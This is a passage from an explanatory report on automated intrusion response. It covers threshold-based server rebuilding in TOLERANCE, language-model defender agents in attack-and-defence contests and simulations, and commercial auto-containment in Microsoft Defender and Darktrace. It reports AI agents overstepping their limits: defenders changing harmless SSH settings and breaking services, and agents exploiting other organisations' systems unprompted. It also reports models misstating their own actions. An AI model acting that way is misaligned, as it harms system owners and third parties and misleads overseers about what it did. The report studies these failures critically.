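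TOLERANCE therefore includes extra servers to cover for those being rebuilt. It needs 2f + 1 + k servers, where f is the number of compromised servers it can tolerate and k is the largest number that may rebuild at once. For example, four servers can survive one compromise and one rebuild at the same time. While k servers rebuild, 2f + 1 remain. At least f + 1 of these are healthy, which is enough to give a user the f + 1 identical replies they need.

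The design needs fewer servers because each one has a protected compartment. The compartment contains the alert software, the program that decides when to rebuild, and a tamperproof service that numbers messages, which stops a compromised server from sending conflicting messages to different servers. Hammar and Stadler assume that an attacker can take over the part of the server that answers users but can never enter the compartment. In his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), Hammar calls this the design's strongest assumption. An attacker who got in could set the server never to rebuild.

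"Correct service" here means that the healthy servers eventually carry out every request, carry out only requests that a client really sent, and all carry them out in the same order. It does not include confidentiality. A single compromised server can leak whatever it stores, and each extra copy gives an attacker another server to steal from. Hammar and Stadler say that cryptography and firewalls could add confidentiality, but leave this for later work. The current design suits a service that must give correct, prompt answers, such as the control system of a power grid, better than a store of medical records.

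### Two decisions and what each one costs

A controller on each server decides at every time step, which lasted a minute in the experiments, whether to rebuild the server or wait. Rebuilding costs 1. Waiting costs nothing if the server is healthy and η if it is compromised, where η is a weight that the designer chooses. The cost of one step is therefore

cost = η × s × (1 − a) + a

where s is 1 for a compromised server and 0 for a healthy one, and a is 1 for rebuilding and 0 for waiting. The controller minimises the long-run average of this cost. Hammar and Stadler set η to 2, so leaving an intruder in place for a minute is as bad as two rebuilds. They also allow a hard limit, under which the controller must rebuild the server after a fixed number of steps whatever the alerts suggest.

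A separate system controller decides how many servers to run. It collects the estimates from all the servers, removes any server that stops reporting, and can add one server per step. Extra servers cost money and slow down the protocol, since more of them have to agree. The system controller therefore solves this problem:

minimise the average of S, subject to availability ≥ ε

Here S is the expected number of healthy servers and ε is the lowest availability the owner will accept. Availability is the fraction of time when at most f servers are compromised or crashed.

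Hammar and Stadler recognised both problems from operations research, the mathematics of running factories and warehouses. One is like a factory manager's problem of when to replace a machine whose wear is hard to see, and the other is like a shopkeeper's problem of when to reorder stock. The solutions to these older problems gave them a good idea of what the best policies would look like.

### How alerts change the probability of compromise

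A controller cannot directly observe whether its server is compromised, so it keeps a probability that it is, called a belief, and updates it at every step with Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the belief starts at 5%. In any minute, the sensors have a 60% chance of raising an alert if the server is compromised and a 10% chance if it is healthy, so an alert is six times as likely on a compromised server.

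A 5% belief that the server is compromised corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Each alert multiplies these odds by six. The first alert raises them to 6 to 19, which is a belief of 6/25, or 24%. The second raises them to 36 to 19, or about 65%. With a threshold of 50%, the controller waits after the first alert and rebuilds the server after the second.

If the minute after the first alert passes without another, the belief that the server is compromised falls from 24% to about 12%, because a compromised server has only a 40% chance of going a minute without an alert, compared with 90% for a healthy one.

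This example ignores new compromises between alerts. The full method first adds the chance that an attacker has broken in since the last step. In the experiments, this chance is 10% per minute, which would raise the belief after the second alert from 65% to about 73%. The full method also uses the number of alerts, weighted by priority, instead of a yes or no.

### Why the best policy is a threshold

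Rebuilding has a fixed cost, while the expected cost of waiting rises with the belief, so the controller needs to know only the point at which the two are equal. Hammar and Stadler show that it should rebuild when

1 ≤ η × b + W

where b is the belief and W is the extra future cost of waiting now.

If a scheduled rebuild is due at the next step, W is zero, because the server will soon be clean either way. The threshold is then 1/η, which is 50% when η is 2. This is the C/L rule for isolating a suspicious machine, with C = 1 and L = 2. Earlier in the schedule, W is positive because an intruder who isn't removed now will probably still be there a minute later. The threshold is therefore lower at first and rises towards 50% as the scheduled rebuild approaches.

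The proof assumes, among other things, that high-priority alerts are more likely during an intrusion. If that isn't true, Hammar and Stadler say a threshold may still come close to the best policy, but they can't guarantee it.

Knowing the form of the policy also makes it much easier to compute. Without scheduled rebuilds, the controller needs only one threshold, and one search method found a policy with an average cost of 0.16 in about 12 minutes. PPO, the learning algorithm behind many of the simulated defenders, took 29 minutes and reached 0.21, though with a wide margin of error. An exact method had not finished after 10,000 minutes.

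The threshold is calculated from the cost formula and the estimated alert rates, and the designers can recalculate it when either changes. In use it looks like an entry in a playbook, though nobody set the figure by hand. By choosing η, people still control how readily the system interrupts its own servers.

### Ten attacks on a test network

Hammar and Stadler built TOLERANCE on a cluster of 13 physical machines. Each server ran Snort, a program that raises alerts about suspicious traffic, and a web service that could read and write a stored value. The server software came in ten versions, each with at least one weakness, such as an easily guessed password or a known flaw. The attacker scanned a server, then guessed its password or exploited the flaw. Once inside, the attacker took part in the protocol normally, stayed silent or sent random messages. Other users generated ordinary traffic,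 so not all alerts came from attacks.

The researchers compared TOLERANCE with three simpler strategies taken from earlier systems. One never rebuilt a server. Another rebuilt servers on a fixed schedule, as most existing designs do. The third also used a schedule, but added a server when alerts reached twice their expected number. The table gives averages from 20 runs of each strategy, all starting with three servers.

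| Strategy | Scheduled rebuild | Availability | Minutes from compromise to rebuild | Steps with a rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | Every 15 or 25 minutes, or never | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| Schedule only | Every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| Schedule only | Every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 | 4% |
| Schedule and extra servers | Every 15 minutes | 95% | 5.4 | 5% |
| Schedule and extra servers | Every 25 minutes | 94% | 6.6 | 3% |
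| No rebuilding | Never | 8% | – | 0% |

Hammar and Stadler describe TOLERANCE's recovery time as an order of magnitude shorter than that of the scheduled strategies, but in their published figures for 15-minute and 25-minute schedules it is about three to six times shorter. TOLERANCE also rebuilt more often than the scheduled strategies in those figures, so some of its advantage could come from extra rebuilding. That can't be the whole explanation, because when the scheduled strategies rebuilt every five minutes, TOLERANCE recovered faster while rebuilding less often.

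The gain in availability from TOLERANCE depends on how much redundancy the service already has. When the service started with nine servers, availability was 99% with a 15-minute rebuild schedule and 100% with TOLERANCE. An owner who has nine servers and can rebuild them using few resources could reasonably prefer a schedule, because it needs no model of the alerts.

The availability figure accounts for compromised and crashed servers but ignores slow replies and servers that are offline for a rebuild, so these percentages do not measure what users experienced. With f = 1 and one server allowed to rebuild at a time, the formula requires four servers, so the runs that began with three were one short until the system added another. If one of the three was compromised and another was offline for a rebuild, a user could not get two matching honest replies, but the figure would still count that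 minute as available.

The attacks were also far more frequent than most services would face. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each healthy server every minute, rebuilding every few minutes makes sense. On a service with one intrusion a year, nearly every alert would be false, and the controller would need much stronger evidence to justify a rebuild.

### When the alert rates are wrong

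The controllers used alert rates estimated from 25,000 samples taken on the same test network, so their model of intrusions was fairly accurate. Hammar and Stadler list dependence on this model as one of the design's two drawbacks.

In the invented example, suppose the sensors raise alerts on healthy servers in 30% of minutes instead of 10%, perhaps after a software update. An alert is then only twice as likely on a compromised server as on a healthy one. Two alerts should raise the belief that a server is compromised from 5% to about 17%, but the controller still calculates 65% and rebuilds the server. A healthy server now has a 9% chance of two alerts in any two minutes, up from 1%, so many of the rebuilds interrupt healthy servers.

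An attacker who works quietly causes the opposite error. If they trigger alerts no more often than ordinary users do, the alerts carry no information, but the controller would still treat each minute without an alert as evidence that the server was healthy. The attacker could hold f servers unnoticed, take one more, and only then begin sending false answers.

Scheduled rebuilding is the defence against this, because it doesn't depend on detection. Hammar limits the time between rebuilds so that the system eventually removes even undetectable intruders. But rebuilds must be frequent enough to stop the attacker from compromising more than f servers within one cycle, according to *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012). The paper treats rebuilding in response to alerts as a supplement that speeds up recovery. TOLERANCE largely reverses this emphasis,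 and the results for the 15-minute and 25-minute schedules suggest that this is the better approach when alerts are informative.

The second drawback that Hammar and Stadler name is that attackers can raise false alarms on purpose, and a flood of alerts would make the controllers rebuild healthy servers. The limit of k simultaneous rebuilds should stop the flood from taking every server offline, but false alarms could still fill the rebuild slots that a compromised server needs.

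Hammar's thesis models the problem as a game in which the attacker chooses at each step between attacking and raising a false alarm. In runs that began with nine servers, the strategy from this game rebuilt in 5% of steps, while a strategy that assumed a fixed attacker rebuilt in 7%. Availability was the same for both. The two strategies faced different attackers, so the figures do not isolate the effect of false alarms. Hammar also finds that the advantage over a fixed schedule shrinks when alerts during attacks look much like false alarms, or when an intrusion is extremely harmful, and that periodic rebuilding can then be the best policy.

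### When one flaw affects every copy

Replication helps only if the servers do not all fail together. According to *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023), the 3f + 1 rule therefore assumes that the servers have no vulnerability in common.

Suppose each of four servers is compromised 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more are then compromised at once about 1.4% of the time, and during that time the service cannot guarantee correct answers. With seven servers, the service can tolerate two compromised servers, and the figure falls to about 0.4%. But if a single flaw lets the attacker into every server at once, the service loses that guarantee 5% of the time, however many servers it has.

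The usual remedy is diversity, which means running different operating systems or separately written programs on the copies. Hammar and Stadler's controllers start each rebuilt server with a randomly chosen version of the software, so an attacker may have to find a new way in. But three of their ten versions had a weak password for the same remote-login program, and all ten ran either Ubuntu or Debian, two closely related operating systems. Hammar writes that diversity and distance between the servers make shared failures less likely, but his model makes the stronger assumption that failures are independent.

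Rebuilding also leaves the original flaw in place. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* notes that an attacker may compromise the restored server again through the same vulnerability. The machines in DARPA's contest tried to repair the flaws, at the risk of breaking the program. TOLERANCE avoids that risk but has to keep rebuilding until somebody supplies a patch.

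A later paper by other researchers, *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), makes a similar simplification. Its planner also keeps beliefs and minimises the expected cost of recovery. It treats each component's recovery progress as independent of the others', which makes the calculation smaller. That seems reasonable for separate office machines but doubtful where one server cannot restart until another is working.

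### A price on downtime or a limit on it

In TOLERANCE, each server's controller weighs the cost of rebuilding against the cost of compromise, while the system controller must meet a minimum level of availability. To see how these two methods can disagree, suppose that each of the same invented servers costs 1,000 a year, and that the service is down whenever too many of them are compromised.

| | Four servers | Seven servers |
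|---|---|---|
| Availability | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| Downtime per year | 123 hours | 33 hours |
| Cost of servers per year | 4,000 | 7,000 |

The three extra servers are worth their cost of 3,000 only if the goal sets the cost of downtime above about 33 an hour. The system runs four servers if that cost is 20 an hour and seven if it is 100.

Running four servers all year meets a limit of 98% but not one of 99%, regardless of how much the downtime matters. The 98% limit allows it even if each hour of downtime costs the owner 10,000, because exceeding the limit doesn't count toward the goal. A limit is better when a contract or regulator has fixed the figure, or when nobody can credibly estimate what an outage costs. If the owner does know the cost, using a limit discards useful information.

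The two methods are closely related mathematically. To solve the problem with a limit, Hammar puts a price on downtime, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and looks for the price at which the best policy just meets the limit. The solution may be a random mixture of two threshold policies. In the example, running seven servers for 40% of the year and four for the rest would average 99% and cost 5,200. The price that makes the two options equally good is again about 33 an hour, so an owner who demands 99% has implicitly accepted roughly that price.

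The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because it applies to a long-run average. An availability of 99.9% permits about eight hours of downtime a year. That could be a few seconds every night or one lost working day, and the difference would matter to a hospital. The experiments set the limit at 90%, which permits 36 days of downtime a year, although the measured availability was far higher. By contrast, the limits on simultaneous rebuilds and on the time between rebuilds apply at every moment, like rules of engagement.

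During a severe attack, there may be no policy that meets the limit. Hammar and Stadler's proof assumes that at least one does, and they suggest adjusting the limit to ensure this. Someone would have to adjust it during the attack, because a limit that no policy can meet gives the controller no reason to prefer an hour of downtime to a day. A penalty on downtime would still make the controller prefer the shorter outage.

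## Language models told to defend a server and keep it running

The owner of a TOLERANCE system sets its minimum availability as a number. The designers of a language-model defender can instead write in its prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work, that it must keep the service running. Other software runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) prints one such prompt in full. CAIBench is a collection of tests from Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. In its 20-minute attack-and-defence contests, two teams receive identical copies of a flawed server. Each team runs one agent that attacks the rival's copy and another that defends its own. The attackers look for two "flags", small text files that stand in for valuable data. An ordinary user's account can read the user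 flag, but only the administrator's account, called root, can read the root flag.

### The defender's instructions

The defender receives the root password for its own server, so it could run almost any command there, and only the text of the prompt restricts it.

| Instruction | Type | What the model must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the flags from attackers | Goal | How much disruption a flag is worth |
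| Look actively for intrusions | Goal | How to divide its time between searching and patching, and what to do about an intruder |
| Patch vulnerabilities but maintain availability | Goal and constraint | Whether to accept a patch that disables a minor function |
| Back up files before changing them | Constraint | When a change has gone badly enough to restore the old file |
| Keep services up and running | Constraint | Whether a short restart breaks the rule |
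| Do not change passwords | Constraint | How to shut out an attacker who has one |
| Do not completely block incoming connections | Constraint | How much blocking is acceptable |
| Do not alter the flag files or install new tools | Constraint | Very little |

The prompt lists backing up files as an objective, although this is a rule about how to work. It mentions keeping the service working six times without giving a figure. The repetition may make the model more cautious, but it doesn't define when the model should stop being cautious.

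Some conflicts are easy to foresee. One of CAIBench's ten servers leaks login details. If an attacker has already read a password, repairing the leak won't lock them out. The obvious remedy is to change the password, but the prompt forbids this. The defender has to stop the attacker another way without disrupting legitimate users. It could end the attacker's session or limit what the account may do, but it may not tighten the permissions on the flag files.

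The contest's scoring is far more precise than the prompt. An automatic checker tests each service every 60 seconds. A team earns 13 points for each round its service passes and loses 5 if the service is down or only partly working, so a failed round leaves it 18 points worse off than a passed one. The rival earns 100 points for the user flag and 200 for the root flag. If the defending team treats the rival's gain as its own loss, the C/L rule for isolating a machine applies with C = 18 and L = 200. Failing one round is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the root flag by more than 9 percentage points.

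The prompt includes none of these figures, only a warning that failed checks lose points. The agent can look up its service's status and its score during the match, so it might infer some of them. The checker is also more lenient than the prompt's wording, because a ten-second restart between two checks loses no points. A model that took "up and running" literally would still avoid such a restart.

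### Twenty-three matches between copies of one model

Researchers from the same project had already used a similar prompt to compare attack with defence. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, an online platform for practising hacking, which supplied about 20 different Linux servers. Every agent on both sides used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so all 46 team results come from one model playing against itself.

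An attacker succeeded if it gained initial access, for example by logging in to the rival's server or running a command there, even if it did not capture a flag. The researchers judged defenders by three standards. The easiest was to patch at least one vulnerability. "Operational defence" also required full marks for availability, which the platform measured, and "complete defence" required all this and that the rival never gained access.

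| Outcome | Teams out of 46 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3% to 42.5% |
| Defender patched a vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2% to 67.8% |
| Operational defence | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9% to 37.9% |
| Complete defence | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6% to 28.2% |

Defenders patched significantly more often than attackers got in (p = 0.019, meaning a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal). The difference was not significant when defenders' success was measured by operational defence (p = 0.81) or complete defence (p = 0.21).

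In one match, the defender made the kind of repair the researchers hoped for. It found a script that started a program in debugging mode, which would have let an outsider run commands. It copied the script, removed the debugging option and restarted the service. It then repaired two flaws in the website's code, and its team kept full marks for availability.

### Why the defenders' advantage disappears

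Only the defenders' standard gets harder over the course of the comparison. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 lost availability points, though they would have counted as successes if the only goal had been to patch flaws. Balassone and colleagues report that defenders often changed settings that were not vulnerable, such as those of SSH, the service administrators use to log in remotely.

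The published match results suggest that patches were not the only cause of lost availability. Seven of the 21 teams that patched nothing also lost availability points. Over all the matches, teams lost 1,870 points to downtime and gained 800 from captured flags. Twelve matches were draws and 11 had a winner. The study attributes three of the wins to captured flags, but in two of those matches each team had captured one flag, so availability decided the result. Availability therefore decided ten of the 11 wins.

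Patched servers were not broken into less often either. Rivals got into 8 of the 25 servers whose defenders had patched something, and 5 of the 21 others. The patches may still have helped, because some attackers may have got in before the patch, and a flaw that is easy to find is easier for defenders to patch and for attackers to exploit. But a defender received credit for patching one flaw even if the attacker used another, so the 54.3% patching rate is weak evidence that the servers were safer.

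The result would change again if attackers had to meet a harder standard. Only six teams (13%) captured a user flag, and one (2%) captured a root flag. The 15% rate of complete defence compares well with those figures, but a defence could count as complete simply because the attacker was incompetent.

The sample is too small to establish the near parity between attack and defence that Balassone and colleagues describe under the stricter standards. For operational defence, the confidence interval for the difference runs from a 13.6-point advantage for defenders to a 22.3-point advantage for attackers. The 46 results also contain less information than 46 independent trials would, because in 16 of the 23 matches either both teams patched something or neither did. This was presumably because the flaws on some servers were easier to find.

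The agents were not fully autonomous, because people sometimes had to redirect them, and the agents did not always follow the guidance. The study covers only one model and Linux servers. Nobody can repeat it on the same platform because Hack The Box closed these contests in June 2025.

Every agent in the study ran on CAI, software built by Alias Robotics, where Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work. The paper ends by urging defenders to adopt tools of this kind quickly, and it recommends CAI. The experiment provides little support for that advice because it included no human defenders or rival software for comparison.

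The company has a stronger interest in the results of CAIBench, because it designed the attack-and-defence servers and entered its own model, alias1. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report that alias1 won 2, tied 4 and lost 4 contests against OpenAI's GPT-5. They also claim that alias1, running in CAI, scored 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent, but that figure compares its best scores from four match-ups with each competitor's scores from a single match-up. Their finding that services often failed or degraded during the matches is easier to trust because it doesn't promote the company's product.

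### A trained defender against an instructed one

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with reinforcement learning in CAGE 4, the simulated network with several cooperating defenders. All the agents on one team ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, while those on the other were trained with the method behind KEEP, one of the two usual reference defenders. The researchers tested each team against several scripted attackers, using two episodes of 500 steps per experiment.

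The team of trained agents averaged −493 points and the language-model team −2,547, where zero is a perfect score. An average run took 45 seconds with trained agents and 78 minutes with language models, about 104 times as long, not counting training time. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting critical services, the language-model team did worse than no defence at all.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of about 2,050 points, even with only two episodes. Rice and colleagues report that KEEP's average over 100 episodes against the usual attacker has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which implies a standard error of roughly 45 points over two episodes. Language models may well vary more than KEEP, so small differences between models or prompts in the Castro study deserve much less confidence.

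KEEP had an advantage in this comparison, however, because it was trained on the reward that decided the score. Castro and colleagues left the reward out of the prompt and asked the model to act as a cybersecurity expert defending a network, because they wanted to see how it would reason in a realistic incident. They acknowledge that this puts a general-purpose model at a disadvantage. A company that writes its goal in a sentence may likewise never tell the model what an outage costs, even if it has a definite figure in mind.

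How the prompt defines each action also matters. When Castro and colleagues left "Remove" undefined, the model assumed it meant disconnecting the machine, but in CAGE 4 it means deleting malicious processes. They did explain that restoring a machine or blocking traffic could disrupt users, and they suspect this warning is why the best-performing language-model agent avoided restoring machines. The warning covered the disruption from restoring a machine, but not the possibly greater harm of leaving an intruder in place.

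Adding more text to the prompt did not reliably help. In preliminary tests, GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,888 with plain instructions and −3,810 with an expert role. o1-mini, a slower OpenAI model designed to reason at greater length, did better with the role, averaging −3,022 against −3,891 with plain instructions. Chance may have affected these averages, but they are a reason to retest a prompt whenever the model changes.

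The prompt also gave the model no option to wait, although the simulator discards commands sent to a busy agent. In one episode, 93 of an agent's 499 stated reasons concerned decoys or analyses that had failed. Some of these may have failed because the agent was still busy. If so, the agent was looking for an attacker's influence in failures that its own instructions had caused.

The model's explanations were not always reliable. Castro and colleagues found cases in which the model attributed a message to the wrong agent or changed the definition of an action. A reader can catch such mistakes only by checking the explanation against what happened on the network.

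GPT-4o-mini was already a small model in 2025, so its result of −2,547 is poor evidence about language models in 2026. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates a newer design by how often the attacker gains another foothold, how often it achieves its final goal, and how often its actions fail or reach a decoy. None of these measures shows whether the defender kept legitimate users offline.

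### Newer figures on broken services

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count that harm separately in *RvB*. They used ten vulnerabilities in a pharmacy management program. One agent attacked the running program and wrote a report, a second used the report to change the source code, and the first then attacked again, for up to five rounds. A repair counted as a true success only if it removed the vulnerability and the service still worked.

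By the fifth round, the defender had fixed 90% of the vulnerabilities without disrupting the service. In a comparison system where the agents simply cooperated, the disruption rate reached 60%. Huang and colleagues conclude from the logs that precise attack reports kept the defender from making indiscriminate changes, such as deleting files that the program needed. This explanation is plausible and suggests that better information can reduce side effects without changing the goal. However, the test covered only ten vulnerabilities in a single program, so each one accounts for 10 percentage points.

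*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the same kind of contest as Huang and colleagues, but the two papers' rates of "fake" defence are probably not comparable. The 2026 paper defines a fake defence as one where the attack fails only because the patch broke the service. Huang and colleagues calculate disruption by subtracting true successes from fake ones, which makes sense only if their fake figure includes every blocked attack.

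*Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) gives the newest figure, which comes from repairs to real software. It describes OpenAI's Defense Factory, which produces patches for partner organisations. By around September 2026, 0.53% of its fixes had been rolled back, or about one in 190. This is far better than the 14 in 25 patching teams that lost availability points in the 2025 matches, but the tasks were very different. The 2025 defenders had 15 minutes on a live server while an attacker was active. The rollback rate also does not count faults that nobody noticed or that a programmer corrected without withdrawing the patch. Like the results of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, it does not measure decisions about whether to interrupt a service.

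### Keeping to a written scope

An agent's authorised scope is the set of systems and actions that its owner has approved. The defenders that altered harmless SSH settings stayed on the right server but exceeded their task. CAIBench's prompt names the server to defend but contains no rule about other machines. That omission matters little in an isolated contest, but it would be serious on a company network, where a defender could follow an intruder's connection to a supplier's server and try to close the connection there.

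Recent models have crossed much clearer boundaries. According to the survey that describes Defense Factory, agents under evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems without human direction. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR, an organisation that evaluates them, independently confirmed this. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

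These findings show that greater capability has not made language models follow written limits reliably, so an organisation should not rely on the prompt alone to keep a defensive agent off other people's machines. They do not give a failure rate for defensive agents. The July agents were being tested on attacking skill, with tools and incentives that a server's defender might not have. A decision to withhold a model shows that its developer considered the problem serious, but not how often an agent defending one server with a short list of actions would exceed its limits. The findings also do not show that language models are unsuitable for defence, because a model that is unsafe with unrestricted access can still write sound patches.

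Software outside the prompt can limit an agent to a list of permitted actions, the reverse of a deny list. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) gives each agent such a list, called a manifest. The agent must submit its decision in a fixed format, and the software rejects any decision that breaks the format or requests an action not on the list. In 13 of 18 trials against a simulated ransomware attack on a small network, the agent made a valid decision to block network traffic, which contained the attack. In four trials the software rejected the agent's decision, and in one the agent made a valid decision to do nothing.

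A decision that the check rejects cannot damage the network, but it doesn't stop the attacker either. The check also leaves the hardest judgement to the model. If a manifest permits blocking, the software can accept a correctly formatted request to block a machine and still cut off the wrong one.

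## Commercial products that contain an attack without asking first

Some commercial security products already cut off machines and accounts during an attack without waiting for approval. Microsoft Defender, a suite that monitors an organisation's computers, accounts, email and cloud applications, does this through a feature called automatic attack disruption. Darktrace, a British security company, sells a comparable feature called Autonomous Response. Most of the defenders described so far worked in contests, simulations or test networks, but these products act on accounts and laptops that people use for work.

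### How Defender chooses what to cut off

Defender collects alerts from all the systems it monitors and groups those that seem to belong to one attack. Grouping helps because a single alert is often ambiguous. An administrator might log in to three servers in a row for legitimate reasons, but an intruder with the administrator's stolen password might do the same. According to Microsoft, Defender then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker is using and contains them. It uses several kinds of machine-learning model, including graph models (which represent links, such as those between accounts and machines), decision trees and small language models.

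Defender has four main responses.

| Action | What happens | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Other machines running Defender refuse traffic to and from the suspect machine | Works even if the suspect machine does not run Defender |
| Isolate device | The suspect machine blocks nearly all its own traffic, except to security services | Workstations only, for a limited time |
| Contain user | Machines running Defender refuse the account's logins, file access and connections | The account stays active elsewhere |
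| Disable user | Defender suspends the account in the organisation's directory | The person cannot sign in until someone enables the account |

trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, a post on a personal blog, explains the practical difference between the first two. Containment depends on the neighbouring machines, so it does little for an infected laptop in a café. Isolation works there because the laptop enforces it. Microsoft introduced automatic isolation as a preview in May 2026.

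An attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, illustrates how Defender chooses among containment actions. According to Microsoft, a user opened a malicious file, which made a legitimate Windows program fetch code from the attacker's server. The code was already running, but the attack had not begun to spread beyond that machine. Defender isolated the machine because this was most likely to contain the attack at once, whereas containing the user's account would have left the code running.

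If that description is accurate, Defender chose the action autonomously. The next step was automation, because Defender started a fixed playbook that an analyst could have started by hand, with a timer to release the machine later.

Microsoft seems to account for the harm that isolation does to a business mainly through limits set in advance. These include the timer and the exclusion of servers from automatic isolation. Defender also responds more mildly on critical machines, where an outage would do more harm. On domain controllers, for example, which check logins for a whole organisation, it blocks particular kinds of traffic and leaves essential functions running.

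Defender can also act against accounts that have done nothing suspicious. When it detects password theft on a machine, a feature called predictive shielding restricts the powerful accounts whose passwords the thief has probably seen there. Some of those passwords would never have been misused, but it's hard to say whether restricting a particular account was a mistake, because nobody can observe what the attacker would have done with it.

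### What 99% precision means

Microsoft reports a precision of 99% or higher for the detectors that trigger containment, meaning that at least 99% of their detections are correct. At 99%, an organisation with a typical network and 20 automatic containments a year would expect about one wrong containment every five years. The error rate could be much higher at a firm whose programmers routinely use the same tools as intruders.

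The figure comes from Microsoft's own data, and Microsoft decides which detections count as correct, using machine learning and its own experts. It tests new detectors in audit mode, where they record what they would have done, and then releases them gradually.

Precision does not measure how many attacks the product misses. A detector this selective has to ignore many weaker signs of an attack, including some that would justify isolating an ordinary laptop under the C/L rule. Microsoft has presumably accepted those misses because customers would switch off a product that kept interrupting their staff.

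### Exemptions and undoing an action

Customers can exempt user accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from Defender's automated responses. Each exemption is a hard constraint on Defender. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exemptions because they weaken protection. To turn off automatic attack disruption entirely, a customer must open a support case and explain why.

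Microsoft's configuration guide states that attack disruption can act without approval even on a group of devices that an administrator has set to a semi-automatic level. The setting is easy to misread because its description says that all remediation actions require approval. Only "No automated response" exempts the group, and it also turns off Defender's other automatic investigations and repairs. A hospital that chose the semi-automatic level to keep a person in charge of its medication server could therefore wrongly assume that attack disruption needs that person's approval.

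To undo an action, staff select the machine or account in Defender's portal and release it. Microsoft warns them to finish investigating first, since an early release may let the attacker resume. Other software can also undo an action by accident. For example, a script that makes sure every current employee has a working account may re-enable one that Defender has just disabled.

### Darktrace's narrower blocks

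Darktrace bases its decisions on what is normal for each device. Its mildest responses block one kind of connection. In the company's own example, the product detects suspicious activity on a shared folder and blocks only connections to the port (a numbered channel for one type of traffic) that file sharing uses. A stronger response restricts the device to its "pattern of life", the activity Darktrace has learned to treat as normal for that device or similar ones. The strongest response quarantines the device.

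In the "Automatic" setting, the product selects one of these responses based on the details of the alert. Customers can instead set a specific response for certain events. This is closer to a playbook, although a learned model still determines what counts as abnormal. Customers can also restrict the product to certain times or devices, or require a person to confirm each action. Darktrace's *Antigena Endpoint*, an older data sheet, describes blocks that last for a set time and quarantines that exempt chosen services, such as remote access.

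Enforcing normal behaviour should disrupt less work than isolation, since most of what people do is normal. But it may fail when people most need to do something unusual. If a hospital's main records system breaks down and staff switch to a backup they have never used, the backup's traffic will look abnormal on every ward.

### The makers' figures and an outside test

Microsoft reports that Defender isolated the machine at QNET 128 seconds after the first alert. Correlating alerts and deciding took 102 of those seconds, and starting and completing the isolation took 26. This is far faster than most security teams could manage, but too slow for the attacks that Kott wants his military agent to stop within seconds. The 128 seconds also exclude any time before detection, and Microsoft's account is inconsistent about when the user opened the file. Its timeline puts this between 08:30 and 09:22,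 but its list of techniques puts it at about 09:23:20, the time of the first alert.

Microsoft's other cases are also successes. Microsoft reports that in August 2023 Defender contained a compromised account at a medical research lab after an attack began at about four on a Friday morning. In a longer case at a public-sector organisation, from June and July 2025, Microsoft describes an intruder who switched to another stolen account whenever Defender blocked one, and who reached at least 14 servers through reused passwords. Microsoft activated predictive shielding partway through. The intruder then looked for passwords elsewhere, compromised three more servers and eventually stopped. The shielding may well have helped, but it is impossible to tell how much from one campaign with no comparison.

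Darktrace's figures concern staff time more than security. The company reports that its product handled 58% of one American municipality's incidents autonomously and saved 4,316 hours of manual work. The number of handled incidents would also rise if the product reacted to harmless events, so it does not measure attacks stopped. Darktrace's product page gives no error rate.

In another of its cases, Darktrace describes a customer that required human confirmation for every action. Malware called XorDDoS arrived in the early hours, when probably nobody was available to confirm anything, and the infection succeeded. Darktrace is confident that its product would have prevented this if it had been allowed to act. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is right that requiring approval in the middle of the night often prevents a response, because nobody is there to give it.

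*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) provides good evidence from outside the two companies that Defender can stop an attack. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attack tool, and they ran the tool against Defender in a laboratory network of eight machines. They meant to test language-model agents that choose Defender's settings, but Defender's own decisions kept affecting the results. In early trials, it contained accounts, isolated machines and stopped the tool so thoroughly that several runs in a row produced almost no data.

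The later trials were less consistent. In two test attacks two days apart, with no settings changed, the number of blocked actions linked to contained accounts rose from 111 to 991. Defender logs an event each time a contained account tries something and fails, so a single decision to contain an account can produce hundreds of events. Alerts left over from earlier tests may also have raised the count. Prinos and Brush began clearing these alerts between runs, but the results still varied. In the last two trials, which shared a starting point, one recorded 926 blocks in a single attack and the other recorded 36 across two attacks.

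After the first test, Defender contained essentially only the account through which the tool had entered. It did not contain any of the other accounts that the tool used, including administrators' accounts. This could be a well-limited response or an incomplete defence. The laboratory had no legitimate users, so the test could not measure how many Defender would have locked out.

### McAfee's update of April 2010

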